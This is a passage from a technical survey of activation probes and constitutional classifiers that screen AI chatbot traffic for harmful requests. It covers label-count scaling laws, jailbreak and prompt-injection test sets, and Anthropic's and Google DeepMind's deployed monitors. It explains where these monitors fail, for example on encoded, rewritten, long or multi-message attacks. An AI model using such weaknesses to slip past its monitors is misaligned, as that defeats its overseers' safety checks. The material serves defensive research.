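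Claude's own habits could have created new shortcuts. If it tended to put "never" in harmful requests, a probe could learn to treat the word as a sign of harm. For each word, a program kept a running count of the pairs that had it only in the harmful request, minus the pairs that had it only in the harmless one. Once the difference reached 30, the word went on a list of words to use in the harmless requests of later pairs. One later pair has "never" in both requests. The first is about how to hold a worker to a debt she can never pay off, and the second is about how to help her out of it.

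The list didn't keep the words balanced. By the end, "never" appeared only on the harmful side in 13,896 more pairs than it appeared only on the harmless side. Further editing cut this difference to 7,377, or 1.4% of the 522,671 pairs, so a rule that flagged every request containing "never" would have an AUROC of 0.507. The effect of one such word is negligible, but a bag-of-words classifier can add up hundreds of small differences. Wu and Wei chart the baseline's scores on their own datasets beside its scores on public ones, but they don't give the values in the text.

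Some of the quality checks also restricted certain words to one side of the pairs. Wu and Wei rejected any pair whose harmful request contained "hack", "steal", "illegal" or a few similar words, but they allowed these words in the harmless twin. In this dataset, "steal" can appear only in harmless requests, the opposite of what a deployed filter would see. They also rejected harmless twins containing phrases such as "without getting caught", so those phrases can appear only in harmful requests. How much this matters depends on how often Claude used these words and phrases.

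A language model that checked the labels disagreed with 5.26% of the pairs, usually because it judged the harmful request too mild or unclear. Wu and Wei kept these pairs. If probes did no better than chance on the disputed requests, their error would stay at about 0.026 or higher. The fitted error on the largest model is about 0.01, so the probe there must match most of the disputed labels. This may be because the requests really are mildly harmful, or because Claude's harmful and harmless requests differ in some way unrelated to harm.

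The team applied the same idea to different questions in the other datasets. The last column of the table shows what they kept from appearing in both training and test data.

| Task | What differs within a pair | What the probe must detect | Kept separate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truth | The answer in a factual statement | A false statement | Relations, such as place of birth |
| Sycophancy | The claim a user makes, with which the assistant agrees | Agreement with a false claim | Relations |
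| Policy violation | The policy clause shown with the same content | A clause that the content breaks | Contents |
| General harm | A few words of a request | A harmful request | Pairs |
| Jailbreak | The same few words, inside a jailbreak | A harmful request | Pairs |
| Prompt injection | The same few words, inside planted text | A harmful request | Pairs |

In a truth pair, one statement might name the branch of the armed forces in which somebody served, and the other a wrong branch. The jailbreak task puts both requests from a general-harm pair in the same wrapper, which is either one of 257 public templates or one of four encodings, such as replacing letters with digits. The prompt-injection task puts both requests in one of 65 passages from public benchmarks, such as an e-mail or the output of a software tool.

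In the last two tasks, the label depends on whether the hidden request is harmful, so a probe that flagged every jailbreak or injection would score no better than chance. This prevents the probe from relying on the format of an attack, but it also makes the injection task different from what an injection filter does. A filter should catch an e-mail that hijacks an assistant even if it only makes the assistant answer a harmless question about stage money.

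### How error depends on model size

Most of the results come from an all-layer probe, of the kind Anthropic uses in production. It reads every layer at every token, smooths the scores over neighbouring tokens and takes the highest. On the truth task with a million labels, its error (1 minus AUROC) fell from 0.18 on the 0.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model to 0.056 on the 72-billion one. Plotted with logarithmic scales on both axes, the errors of the seven Qwen2.5 models lie close to a straight line. That is the pattern of a power law,

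E(N) = A·N^(−α)

where N is the number of parameters in billions, A is the error the line gives for a model with 1 billion, and α is how steeply the line falls. The fit gives A = 0.147 and α = 0.216. Doubling the size of the model multiplies the error by 2^(−0.216), or 0.86.

Other model families follow lines with different slopes. A doubling multiplies the error by 0.76 for Qwen3.5 and by 0.93 for Ministral-3, although Wu and Wei had only three sizes of Ministral-3.

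### How error depends on labels

E(N) is the floor, the error that remains when more labels no longer help. Without any labels the error is 0.5, so training has to cover a distance of 0.5 − E(N). Let D₀ be the number of labels that covers half of it. Wu and Wei compared several standard curves and chose one in which the share of the distance left after D labels is

D₀ / (D₀ + D)

This share is a half when D equals D₀, a quarter at three times D₀ and a tenth at nine times D₀. On the truth task, D₀ fell from 8,177 labels for the smallest Qwen2.5 model to 243 for the largest, roughly in proportion to 1/√N. They therefore replaced the seven separate values with D₀ = B/√N, where B is the same for every size. Substituting this and multiplying the top and bottom of the fraction by √N gives

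E(N,D) = E(N) + (0.5 − E(N)) · B/(B + D√N)

For truth, B is 3,427. Qwen2.5-7B has 7.62 billion parameters, so its floor is 0.147 × 7.62^(−0.216), or 0.095, and the distance to cover is 0.405. The halfway point is 3,427/√7.62, or about 1,240 labels.

| Labels | Share of distance left | Error |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.554 | 0.32 |
| 10,000 | 0.110 | 0.14 |
| 100,000 | 0.012 | 0.10 |

Going from 1,000 to 10,000 labels lowers the error by 0.18, and the next 90,000 lower it by only 0.04. According to the formula, only a better model or a better probe would lower it much further beyond 100,000 labels.

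The formula predicts errors much better than it predicts label counts, because where a curve is nearly flat, a small mistake in the predicted error corresponds to a large mistake in the number of labels. The formula predicts that Qwen2.5-7B needs about 7,900 labels to reach an error of 0.15 on truth, but in the experiment it needed 16,000. The formula also predicts that an error of 0.10 is just reachable, but the measured error never fell that low within a million labels.

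The mismatch is far larger on general harm, where the formula gives about 690 labels for an error of 0.05, compared with 19,000 in the experiment. Error falls quickly at first and then more slowly than the formula predicts. Adding a constant for the steepness of the curve cuts the average deviation here from 0.040 to 0.012, but Wu and Wei keep the simpler version for the all-layer probe because the extra constant makes little difference on most tasks.

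They also tested whether a fit to the smaller models in a family predicts the error of the next larger model. With the largest number of labels, 72% of predictions were within 0.02 of the measured error, compared with 47% over the whole learning curve. The method is therefore less dependable for a developer who has few labels.

Wu and Wei also used the laws to decide whether more labels or a larger model would reach a target error with the smaller product of parameters and labels. They chose correctly in 33 of 45 cases, compared with 26 for a simple rule that moves to a larger model once the current curve flattens. The 45 cases exclude any in which the two products differed by less than a factor of two. This measure leaves out the cost of producing a label. A company also often can't make this choice, because its probe usually reads the model it has already decided to deploy.

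### Labels needed for six tasks

The next table shows how many labels the all-layer probe needed, read from the measured curves. A dash means that a million labels were not enough.

| Task | 7B: error 0.20 | 7B: 0.10 | 7B: 0.05 | 72B: error 0.20 | 72B: 0.10 | 72B: 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| General harm | 96 | 920 | 19,000 | 32 or fewer | 120 | 790 |
| Prompt injection | 250 | 8,200 | – | 34 | 1,300 | 83,000 |
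| Sycophancy | 870 | 3,000 | – | 280 | 780 | 2,200 |
| Policy violation | 2,600 | 220,000 | – | 1,100 | 88,000 | – |
| Jailbreak | 5,000 | – | – | 540 | 20,000 | – |
| Truth | 6,200 | – | – | 480 | 2,900 | – |

On the public datasets, the same kind of probe on the same 7B model had a median error of 0.10 with 32 labels. Reaching that error took 920 labels on general harm, 29 times as many, and about 250 times as many on prompt injection. How many labels seem sufficient therefore depends heavily on how easy the test is. Still, 920 labels is not many for distinguishing requests that share most of their words, so the few-shot papers were right that probes can learn from small training sets.

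Lowering the error on general harm from 0.10 to 0.05 took another 18,000 labels with the 7B model but only 670 with the 72B model. Model size helped much less with policy violation, where the 72B model still needed 88,000 labels to reach an error of 0.10. Some of these labels come from human votes, some from lists of categories and some from language models, so Wu and Wei suspect the cause is label noise, which a larger model can't predict.

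On the 7B model, reaching an error of 0.20 took 96 labels for the general-harm requests alone and 5,000 when they were put inside jailbreaks. Part of this increase may come from requests the model can't decode. About one jailbreak text in five encodes its request, for instance by shifting each letter 13 places. If the model can't decode the request, its activations contain little about the request's harm, and more labels won't help.

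*Segment-Level Coherence for Robust Harmful Intent Probing in LLMs* supports this explanation. Probes trained on plain text had an AUROC of about 0.60 on requests written in ciphers the model didn't know. After the researchers fine-tuned the model to read the ciphers, the best of the same probes reached about 0.99 without retraining. A model that can't read an encoded request is also unlikely to give a harmful answer to it, so these misses matter less in practice than the score suggests.

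Truncating long texts may also have made the jailbreak task harder. Wu and Wei cut texts to 512 tokens for the all-layer probe, but their templates are up to 4,000 characters long, typically closer to 1,000 tokens. If the cut removed the end of a text, it would sometimes have removed the request too.

### Why some tasks need more labels

The scaling laws describe how the tasks differ but not why. To look for an explanation, Checkervarty trained probes for three properties of a conversation: whether the situation is high-stakes, whether a reply could harm a person, and whether a reply follows the user's instruction. With generated training data, a probe typically needed 22 examples to make half of its improvement on high stakes or harm, and 164 on instruction following.

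Each property covers several kinds of conversation. The three properties were about equally easy to learn within one kind, but they differed in how well examples of one kind could replace examples of another. Checkervarty measured this with a ratio R, the number of mixed examples a probe needs to match one example of the kind it will be tested on. R is 1 if every kind is equally useful, and it equals the number of kinds, K, if only examples of the right kind help.

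A developer can estimate R without tracing any learning curves. Let T be the average AUROC of a probe trained on one kind and tested on the others. The estimate is

R = 1 + 2(K − 1)(1 − T)

which gives 1 when transfer is perfect and K when it is no better than chance. The table applies it to the typical values for real conversations.

| Property | Kinds (K) | Transfer (T) | Estimated R | Measured R |
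|---|---|---|---|---|
| High-stakes situation | 4 | 0.87 | 1.8 | 1.5 |
| Harmful reply | 4 | 0.75 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| Followed instruction | 6 | 0.59 | 5.1 | 4.7 |

The match is close partly because it uses typical values. For individual kinds of conversation, the estimate was within a factor of two in 12 of 14 cases. Three properties are also too few to establish a general rule. But the experiment gives a developer a reason to list the kinds of harm a filter must cover before deciding how many labels to buy, since each kind that the others don't cover needs its own examples.

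Poor transfer between kinds could also help explain why jailbreaks need so many labels, since the requests come in 261 different wrappers and a probe trained on some may do poorly on others. This is a guess, because Wu and Wei did not measure transfer between wrappers.

The two studies found different effects of model choice. In Checkervarty's experiments, the choice of probed model, text generator and prompt together explained less than 10% of the variation in the halfway point, the number of examples a probe needed for half its improvement. On Wu and Wei's truth task, going from the smallest to the largest Qwen2.5 model cut the halfway point by a factor of 34. The reason for the discrepancy is unclear, but the studies used different models, tasks and definitions of the halfway point.

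### Choosing a probe for the number of labels

The all-layer probe is often a poor choice when labels are few. Wu and Wei compared it with a last-token probe, which reads one layer at the last token of the prompt. On Qwen2.5-32B, the last-token probe has 5,120 weights and the all-layer probe has 327,680. On truth, the last-token probe was better until about 9,100 labels, when the all-layer probe overtook it. A fit to the smaller models had predicted a crossover at 9,300.

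On the 32B model, the last-token probe covers half the distance to its predicted floor with about 63 labels, while the all-layer probe needs 1,356. The last-token probe has fewer weights to set, which helps when there is little data. It also starts with a rough summary of the prompt, because the model has already combined information from earlier tokens by the time it reaches the last one. The all-layer probe has to learn which tokens matter from only one label per text. But the last-token probe's predicted floor is higher, at 0.077 compared with 0.065, because the single list of activations it reads is missing some useful information.

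Another experiment suggests that some of the missing information is in earlier tokens. Wu and Wei kept to a single layer but let a probe learn how much weight to give each of the last 64 tokens. With 100 labels, this probe did worse than the last-token probe on all three models they tried, but with 10,000 it did better by 0.025 to 0.046. Replacing the linear probe with a small neural network made almost no difference on average, even with a million labels.

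The number of labels the all-layer probe needs to outperform the simple probe varies with the model. On truth, it first led at 10,000 labels on the three largest Qwen2.5 models and at about 32,000 on the four smaller ones. On the 72B model, it trailed by 0.28 in AUROC with 32 labels and led by less than 0.005 with a million, so choosing it too early can lower AUROC much more than keeping the simple probe too long. On the 0.5B model, its lead with a million labels was 0.08.

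Wu and Wei then drew 200 combinations of model and number of labels across the six tasks. Choosing by the scaling laws gave the better probe, or one within 0.005 of it, in 82% of the combinations. Always switching at 10,000 labels did so in 68%, and always using the all-layer probe in 61%. The laws are most useful for planning before a model is available. Once it is, a developer can train both probes and compare them on held-out labels, since fitting a probe takes little compute.

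The last-token probe's error also depends on which layer it reads. On the truth task with 100,000 labels, the best layer was always between 64% and 80% of the way through the network. Using that layer instead of the last one lowered the error by 0.018 to 0.085, and the smallest models improved the most.

### Whether the counts are minimums for deployment

A real filter faces a harder task than these experiments, which is a reason to expect it to need at least as many labels. But three features of the experiments push the numbers up, so they aren't reliable minimums.

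The main results come from base models, which have not had the further training that makes a chatbot. Wu and Wei also trained last-token truth probes on the chatbot versions of the Qwen2.5 models, with up to 100,000 labels. These probes had lower errors than the base-model probes at every size. By the fitted curves, the probe on the 7B chatbot gets halfway to its error floor with about 6 labels, compared with about 100 for the base model. One possible reason is that the team put every text into a chat format, which ends with a marker that opens the assistant's turn. A chatbot has been trained more than a base model to prepare its answer at that marker.

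The label counts in the table also come from an older family of models. At 8 billion parameters, the all-layer probe's halfway point on truth is about 1,200 labels for Qwen2.5 and 140 for Qwen3.5.

The third feature is that each harmful text is paired with a similar harmless one, while most harmless messages to a chatbot look nothing like a harmful request. *Segment-Level Coherence* shows how much this can matter. It scored probes by the area under the curve at false-positive rates between 0.1% and 10%, with a logarithmic scale that gives more weight to the strictest thresholds. Its new probe on Llama 3.1 scored 96% when the harmless texts were ordinary chatbot conversations, but 68% on a collection in which harmful and harmless conversations were both about biology. The harmful texts also differed between the two tests, so the harmless ones may not account for the whole gap.

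Other features make the numbers too low. The training and test requests for general harm come from the same sources, and Claude rewrote them under the same instructions. The jailbreak and injection tests use new pairs of requests but draw on the same wrappers and passages as the training data. A new jailbreak template would be a harder test, and the earlier transfer results give little reason to expect that more labels of the old kinds would make up for the added difficulty. The truth and sycophancy tests are stricter because they use relations that don't appear in training. But a developer can't assume that a probe which transfers from places of birth to causes of death would also transfer between kinds of attack.

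A probe can also meet the error targets in the table and still miss many harmful texts at a low false-positive rate. If the scores of harmful and harmless texts follow bell curves of the same width, an error of 0.05 means a recall of 50% at a 1% false-positive rate and 22% at 0.1%. Catching 90% of harmful texts at a 1% false-positive rate would then require an error of about 0.005. The 72B model's lowest fitted floor across the six tasks is higher, at 0.009 on general harm. These false-positive rates are for the harmless twins, so a threshold that flags 1% of them would probably flag a smaller share of ordinary traffic.

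Real scores don't follow bell curves exactly, and small changes in AUROC can come with large changes in recall. In the *Segment-Level Coherence* experiments, a new way of combining token scores raised AUROC on biology from 0.974 to 0.982 and improved recall at a 1% false-positive rate by 36%.

Wu and Wei checked whether their curves describe the share of harmful texts missed at a strict threshold. They refitted the laws to the miss rates at 1% and 0.1% false positives, starting from 0.99 and 0.999, the miss rates of a classifier that guesses. For the all-layer probe, the average deviation on a task was at most 0.058 at 1% false positives and 0.033 at 0.1%, similar to the deviations for the ordinary error. This suggests that recall improves with similar regularity. But they report only how well the curves fit, not the miss rates, so a developer can't look up how many labels would give 80%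 recall. The good fit at 0.1% may also be weaker evidence than it seems, because a curve that starts at 0.999 and barely falls will fit well if most probes miss nearly everything at that threshold.

The counts are therefore better evidence of relative difficulty than of the minimum number of labels needed for deployment. A probe on a newer chatbot may reach the same AUROC with fewer labels, and a filter that must work at a 0.1% false-positive rate on unfamiliar attacks may need many more, or different ones. The number of labels needed rises roughly fiftyfold when the same requests appear inside jailbreaks, but that figure assumes wrappers seen in training. Wu and Wei's existing data would allow a stricter test, with some of the 261 wrappers used only in the test set.

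## Probes in production at Anthropic and Google DeepMind

Wu and Wei counted labels on research datasets, while Anthropic and Google DeepMind have described probes built to monitor real users. Anthropic's probes are meant to detect requests and answers about biological, chemical and similar weapons, and Google DeepMind's are meant to detect help with cyberattacks. Anthropic's researchers used tens of thousands of machine-written examples for an early version, while Google DeepMind's used about 3,000. Neither team tried to find the smallest number that would work, so a filter may need far more or far fewer examples than they used.

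### Seventy thousand machine-written prompts

In a 2025 study of low-compute monitoring, Cunningham and colleagues trained probes on about 70,000 prompts written by Claude models. Half were attempts to get information about building biological weapons, and the rest were harmless. For comparison, the team fine-tuned smaller models from the monitored model's family on the same prompts.

They tried three linear probes. The first averages the activations over all the tokens of a prompt. It did worse than the smallest fine-tuned model, which uses about 0.6% as much compute as the monitored model. The second has the same weights but scores each token separately. It keeps a running average, updated at each token by averaging the new score equally with the previous running average, and reports the highest value reached. This probe did better than a fine-tuned model using 2% of the monitored model's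 compute, but worse than one using 9%. The third probe reads the last token of a question about biological harm added after the prompt, and it did about as well as the second.

The first two probes learned from the same labels and have the same weights, so they differ only in how they combine token scores. Averaging dilutes the scores from a dangerous passage in a long prompt, and more labels of the same kind would not have fixed that.

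People whom Anthropic had invited to break its safeguards wrote about 2,500 of the harmful test prompts. But they were attacking a different system, and nobody had yet tried to fool the probes themselves.

In the same study, a developer who compared classifiers only on new synthetic prompts from the training source would have rejected one of the best. The team made this classifier by retraining only the last layer of the monitored model, and it performed about as well as a separate model that took 25% as much compute to run as that model. But on the new synthetic prompts, its loss (the quantity minimized in training) was similar to that of much smaller models that did far worse on the real test.

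### How a written constitution produces labels

The prompts came from an early version of a method that Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) describe in *Constitutional Classifiers*. The method starts with a constitution, which is a plain-language list of the kinds of content to block and to allow. A language model without safety training writes requests in each category, then writes harmful and harmless answers to them. Another model removes any refusals. Software then translates and paraphrases the examples or puts them into known jailbreak formats, which changes the wording but should not change the label.

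Each example takes its label from the category the model was asked to write about, so nobody has to label the examples one by one. A developer who changes the policy can edit the list of categories and generate a new training set. However, the labels are accurate only if the generated text fits its category. The team left one batch of machine-written attacks and harmless counterparts out of its later classifiers because many of the "harmless" examples were too close to the forbidden categories.

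For a classifier meant to block help with chemical weapons, the allowed categories include ordinary chemistry, such as the properties of cleaning products, ordinary requests on other subjects, and crimes unrelated to chemistry, such as making a fake ID. Requests in the last group are harmful, but this classifier has to let them through. With all three groups in training, neither chemistry nor criminal intent alone is enough to predict the label.

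Sharma and colleagues tested these examples by removing them while keeping a separate pool of ordinary harmless texts. Including the examples improved the classifiers' ability to stop attacks by more than 40%. Leaving out any one of the three groups also weakened the classifiers, especially the one that reads answers.

A text's source may still indicate whether it is harmful, because all the harmful examples came from the generation method, while the separate pool from outside contractors is entirely harmless. The same models wrote both harmful and harmless texts, which should weaken this cue.

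These fine-tuned classifiers improved with more data and with more ways of rewriting each example, but the team reports the size of the training set only in relative terms. The team also put labelled examples in the prompt of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the kind of baseline missing from the comparison between LEC and GPT-4o. More examples generally helped, but the prompted model still did worse than a smaller model fine-tuned on the full training set.

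### A test set that was new to only one classifier

The 2025 system had two classifiers, one for requests and one for answers. Sharma and colleagues tested both on a set built from jailbreak attempts that used rewriting methods absent from training, which they called out-of-distribution. The answer classifier did better on this set than on the in-distribution one, whereas classifiers usually do worse on out-of-distribution data.

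The new methods changed the requests, but the answer classifier reads only the model's answers, which may look much like those in its training data. The set was therefore out of distribution for the request classifier but not necessarily for the answer classifier.

Sharma and colleagues suggest a second reason. The unfamiliar jailbreaks more often damaged the model's ability to answer sensibly, and strange answers may be easier to flag. Neither reason implies that the answer classifier works well on harmful answers that differ from those in its training data. Testing that would require such answers, whether or not the requests are also unfamiliar.

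### One label for a whole conversation

In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham and colleagues replaced the two classifiers with one that reads each answer together with its request. They also trained a probe on all layers of Claude Sonnet 4 to do the same job.

The probe has to give a score while the model is still writing its answer, but each training label covers a whole exchange. A harmful exchange and a harmless one can open with the same polite sentence. If training pushed the score at every token towards the label of its exchange, the probe would learn to give that sentence a probability of harm of about one half.

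To avoid this, the team first averaged the scores over 16 neighbouring tokens, so that one odd token could not trigger an alarm. They then weighted each position's contribution to the training loss by

w_t = exp(z_t) / Σ exp(z_s)

where z_t is the averaged score at position t, before the sigmoid function, and the sum runs over all positions s. Suppose an exchange has four positions with scores of −4, −4, −4 and 2. The last one gets 99% of the weight. If the exchange is harmful, training concentrates on the suspicious position and mostly ignores the opening. If it is harmless, nearly all the penalty falls on the false alarm.

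Averaging and weighting each reduced the number of attacks that got through, and using both worked best. Reading every layer also helped. The best probe let through about 1.4% of the attacks in a test set of about 7,000 exchanges. The testers who wrote those attacks had not contributed to the training data, so the probe could not have benefited from recognising their habits. The hate-speech classifiers had benefited in that way from three prolific Twitter accounts.

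The probe used only about a quarter of the available synthetic exchanges, and adding more did not improve it. This fits Wu and Wei's learning curves, which also flatten. But Cunningham and colleagues do not give the size of the full set, so readers can't tell how many examples the probe used.

### Calibration on ordinary conversations

When every classifier was set to refuse 0.1% of WildChat conversations, the probe did almost as well as a classifier fine-tuned from Claude Haiku 4.5, a small commercial model, and better than one fine-tuned from a model about a third of that size. It also flagged more harmless scientific requests than the fine-tuned classifiers. Classifiers can therefore have the same false-alarm rate on WildChat but different rates on scientists' requests, because scientists write only a small share of those conversations.

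The 2025 classifiers show how large the difference can be. The table gives the share of harmless or ordinary material that they blocked.

| Material | Share blocked |
|---|---|
| Random Claude.ai conversations | 0.38% more than without the classifiers |
| WildChat conversations about chemistry | 3.4% more than without the classifiers |
| Chemistry questions from MMLU, a general knowledge test | 1.50% |
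| Chemistry questions from GPQA, a graduate-level science test | 26.05% |

Sharma and colleagues found that larger classifiers generally made fewer of these mistakes on the two chemistry tests. They take this as a sign that the smaller ones did not understand the chemistry well enough. If so, more labels would help less than a better model.

### Passing suspicious traffic to a second classifier

In the final Anthropic system, the probe scores every exchange and passes those above a low threshold to a second-stage classifier fine-tuned from Haiku 4.5. The system then decides using both scores, weighting the probe's at 0.55 and the classifier's at 0.45. In December 2025, Anthropic tested the system on real Claude Sonnet 4.5 traffic, alongside the live service. The probe passed about 5.5% of exchanges to the classifier, and the system flagged 0.05% of all exchanges for refusal.

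The cost of such a system is

C = C₁ + f·C₂

where C₁ and C₂ are the costs of running each stage on one exchange and f is the share passed on. Let C₂ be 1. An earlier version had a first stage costing about a third as much and passed on about 10% of traffic, so C was roughly 0.33 + 0.10 = 0.43. The probe's cost is close to zero, which leaves 0.055. That is about an eighth of 0.43 and matches the saving that Cunningham and colleagues report.

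A first stage can also use a weaker probe because its false alarms do not lead directly to refusals. If scores follow bell curves, as assumed earlier, a probe with an error of 0.05 catches only 22% of harmful texts at a 0.1% false-positive rate, but 77% at 5.5%. The other 23% never reach the second stage, so the probe still needs high recall. To pass on 99% of harmful texts at that 5.5% false-positive rate, it would need an error of about 0.003.

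Combining the probe's score with the Haiku classifier's improves results further. The two were trained on the same kind of data but made fairly different mistakes, and together they did better than a combination of two fine-tuned classifiers. The team used the test data to choose the weights for this comparison, though equal weights worked nearly as well.

### Reading the 0.05% refusal rate

Cunningham and colleagues compare the 0.05% with the 0.38% of the 2025 paper, but the older figure comes from a system with a different constitution and looser thresholds. Their own version of the older design refused 0.073% of production traffic, so most of the apparent improvement came before they added the probe. The table compares their four systems. A serious failure is a single method that got the model to answer more than five of eight dangerous test questions in substantial detail.

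| System | Relative computing cost | Production traffic refused | Serious failures found | Test queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate request and answer classifiers | 100 | 0.073% | 13 | 695,000 |
| One classifier for the whole exchange | 150 | 0.038% | 2 | 226,000 |
| Two fine-tuned stages | 27.8 | 0.036% | 5 | 569,000 |
| Probe, then fine-tuned classifier | 3.5 | 0.050% | 1 | 198,000 |

The cost saving is large and clear. The last system refused slightly more traffic than the two before it, but the measurements come from different periods and models.

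The evidence that it is also the hardest to break is weaker, because it rests on one failure in 198,000 queries. At the first system's failure rate, that many queries would produce 3.7 failures on average. If failures occurred independently, testers would still find one or none about 12% of the time.

The refusal rate also differs from the false-positive rate. Some of the 0.05% may have been real attempts to get dangerous information, so false alarms made up at most 0.05% of traffic. Cunningham and colleagues do not report how many refusals were correct. The refusal rate doesn't measure recall either, since a filter that missed every attack could have the same rate.

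### Why probes trained on short prompts miss long attacks

Google DeepMind's probes monitor requests to Gemini 2.5 Flash for attempts to get help with cyberattacks. Kramár and colleagues trained them on 3,175 examples: 1,928 short attack prompts, 1,206 ordinary short prompts and 41 attacks spread over several messages. Security experts chose and labelled the short attack prompts. The team also mentions training on harmless security questions but gives no separate count for them, so the exact balance of harmful and harmless labels is unclear.

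The team trained each kind of probe from 100 random starting points, then used separate labeled examples to choose the best one and set its threshold. This validation set contained 8,283 ordinary prompts and 483 short attacks, nearly three times as many examples as the 3,175 in the training set. A developer following the same procedure would need labels for validation as well as training.

The training attacks were under 10,000 tokens long, but Gemini accepts inputs of about a million. To test long inputs, the researchers placed short harmful or harmless requests before, after or between large collections of public code. The harmless versions averaged more than 900,000 tokens.

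Averaging over tokens fails here because the code has far more tokens than the attack. Suppose each token of a 500-token attack scores 3 and each token of code scores −3. The attack alone averages 3, but inside 900,000 tokens the average is −2.997, almost the same as for code without an attack.

An attention probe learns how much weight to give each token, but this helps less in long prompts. If each attack token gets 100 times the weight of a code token, an attack alongside 500 tokens of code has 99% of the total weight. The same attack has only about 5% in a 900,000-token prompt.

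Taking the single highest score avoids this dilution but causes false alarms. If each harmless token has a one-in-a-million chance of scoring above the threshold, a 1,000-token prompt triggers an alarm 0.1% of the time and a 900,000-token prompt 59% of the time.

Kramár and colleagues selected a compromise design that computes weighted averages within windows of ten tokens and takes the highest one. Code elsewhere in the prompt cannot dilute an attack, and a stray token has less influence because it shares its window with nine others.

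### Results across changes in traffic

The table shows the percentage of harmless prompts each detector flagged and the percentage of attacks it missed. The "rewritten" attacks are short ones that another Gemini model put in a different form.

| Detector | Ordinary coding prompts flagged | Long harmless prompts flagged | Short attacks missed | Long attacks missed | Multi-message attacks missed | Rewritten attacks missed |
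|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, average | 1.05 | 0.5 | 13.7 | 99.1 | 63.3 | 47.6 |
| Linear probe, highest running average | 1.01 | 13.6 | 11.4 | 1.7 | 5.4 | 14.2 |
| Attention probe | 0.3 | 0.0 | 10.0 | 87.9 | 35.9 | 43.4 |
| Attention probe, ten-token windows | 0.7 | 1.2 | 8.6 | 3.0 | 26.3 | 42.5 |
| Attention probe, also trained on long prompts | 0.6 | 1.2 | 9.4 | 1.3 | 29.3 | 35.5 |
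| Gemini 2.5 Flash with a prompt | 0.3 | 0.7 | 8.6 | 6.1 | 13.5 | 20.7 |

Ten-token windows cut the share of long attacks missed from 87.9% to 3.0% without any long training examples. The percentages in that column suggest a test set of about 231 attacks, so 3.0% would be seven misses. The ordinary attention probe flagged none of the harmless long prompts and missed most of the long attacks, although the researchers write that such probes raise too many false alarms on long inputs.

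Testing probes on data from the same source as their training data would have favoured the wrong design. On a group of public datasets split this way, ordinary attention probes were among the best that Kramár and colleagues tried.

The results may understate how well linear probes can perform. The team had tuned its training software for larger probes, and on the public datasets its linear probe had a median AUROC of about 0.81, compared with about 0.95 for an ordinary logistic regression from earlier work. Better training would probably improve the first two rows, but averaging would still dilute the signal from a short attack.

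The windows helped much less with other changes. The selected probe missed about a quarter of the attacks spread over several messages, perhaps because only 41 training examples were of this kind. It also missed 42% of the rewritten attacks, twice as many as Gemini 2.5 Flash missed with written instructions and no training examples. Kramár and colleagues conclude that broad generalisation requires both varied training data and a suitable design.

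Training on long prompts gave similar results to the windows but cost 22 times as much, because it needed more computing, not more labels. A developer can make a long example by placing a known attack among public code, and the attack's label still applies. But a 900,000-token prompt produces as many lists of activations as 900 prompts of 1,000 tokens each. The full set did not fit in the processors' memory, so the team had to load it in pieces.

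Kramár and colleagues also used AlphaEvolve, a Google system that repeatedly rewrites a program and keeps the versions that score best, to design a probe. After about 2,500 attempts, it produced a design that missed 4.8% of long attacks. That result is less independent than the one for windows, because the search used scores on long prompts.

### The price of a false alarm

To set thresholds, the Google DeepMind team weighted each kind of error by how bad they judged it to be. A false alarm on ordinary traffic had a weight of 50, a missed attack 5, and a false alarm on a harmless security question 2. In an earlier version, a missed attack had a weight of 1. With the same training labels but the earlier weights, the selected kind of probe flagged 0.21% of ordinary coding prompts instead of 0.7%, but it missed 17% of short attacks instead of 9%, and 70% of rewritten ones instead of 42%.

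Even the lower rate is above the 0.1% that Anthropic's researchers allowed on WildChat. But the comparison is unfair to Google's probe, because its ordinary test prompts were all about coding, which is much closer to hacking than most conversations are.

Like Anthropic, Google DeepMind combined its probe with a language model. The probe decides prompts that score above an upper threshold or below a lower one, and Gemini 2.5 Flash decides the rest. Sending about 8% of prompts to Flash gave a lower weighted error than using either the probe or Flash alone. The uncertainty ranges overlap, so the cost saving is better established than the accuracy gain. Google has since drawn on this work to add probes for detecting cyberattacks to Gemini, but the paper doesn't report a refusal rate from live use.

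### Newer filters and unpublished counts

When Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, it reported that the model's safeguards triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions on average and sometimes caught harmless requests. This figure is hard to compare with the earlier false-alarm rate of 0.05%, because a session can contain many requests and the newer safeguards covered more subjects.

Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company deliberately set its cybersecurity classifiers to block many requests that were probably harmless, to leave a margin for error. A new classifier then stopped one reported way around the safeguards in over 99% of cases, but it also flagged more ordinary coding and debugging. Anthropic later described four categories its classifiers should separate and counted debugging as benign, so those blocks are errors. It also expects to block a large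 fraction of a category called "low-risk dual use", which includes scanning public systems. Whether those blocks count as false positives depends on the policy, so more labels would not settle the question.

*Claude's Benchmark Problems* (2026), an article from DeepLearning.AI, reports that Fable 5's score on the hardest part of GPQA, a science benchmark, fell from 93.18% to 55.56% when outside testers ran it with the safeguards affecting the results. If blocked questions counted as wrong and were about as difficult for the model as the rest, the filters blocked about 40% of the questions.

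By August, Anthropic had rewritten its biology constitution, generated new training data and retrained the classifier. *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) reports that this cut the number of biology requests redirected to a weaker model by about 85%. The new constitution allowed more uses, so the reduction reflects the change in policy as well as any improvement in the classifier. The system card for the next version, Fable 5.1, reports fewer false positives than Fable 5 had at launch, though the safeguards were still more likely to trigger than those of Opus 5, another Anthropic model.

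Neither company has published how many labels its deployed filters use for each area of harm. Google DeepMind's 3,175 examples cover one area in a research experiment, and Anthropic's 70,000 prompts come from an early study of biological weapons. The papers on the later systems also don't include a learning curve with actual label counts or an estimate of how many harmful requests the filters miss in live traffic. A developer can copy the probe designs and the two-stage arrangement from these papers but can't tell from them how many labeled examples to buy.

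## Adding labels from real traffic

Most of the classifiers described so far were trained on benchmarks or machine-written texts, while a deployed filter classifies what users send. A developer can reduce the mismatch by labelling some messages from the filter's own traffic. This is slow because nearly all of those messages are harmless, so the developer needs to know how much a few labels help and which messages to label.

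### Synthetic conversations, then 32 examples from the target setting

In *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*, McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025) trained probes on machine-written texts and tested them on datasets from other sources. The probes detect high-stakes conversations, in which a chatbot's answer could have serious consequences. This category is broader than harm. A question about chest pain is high-stakes, but no filter should block it.

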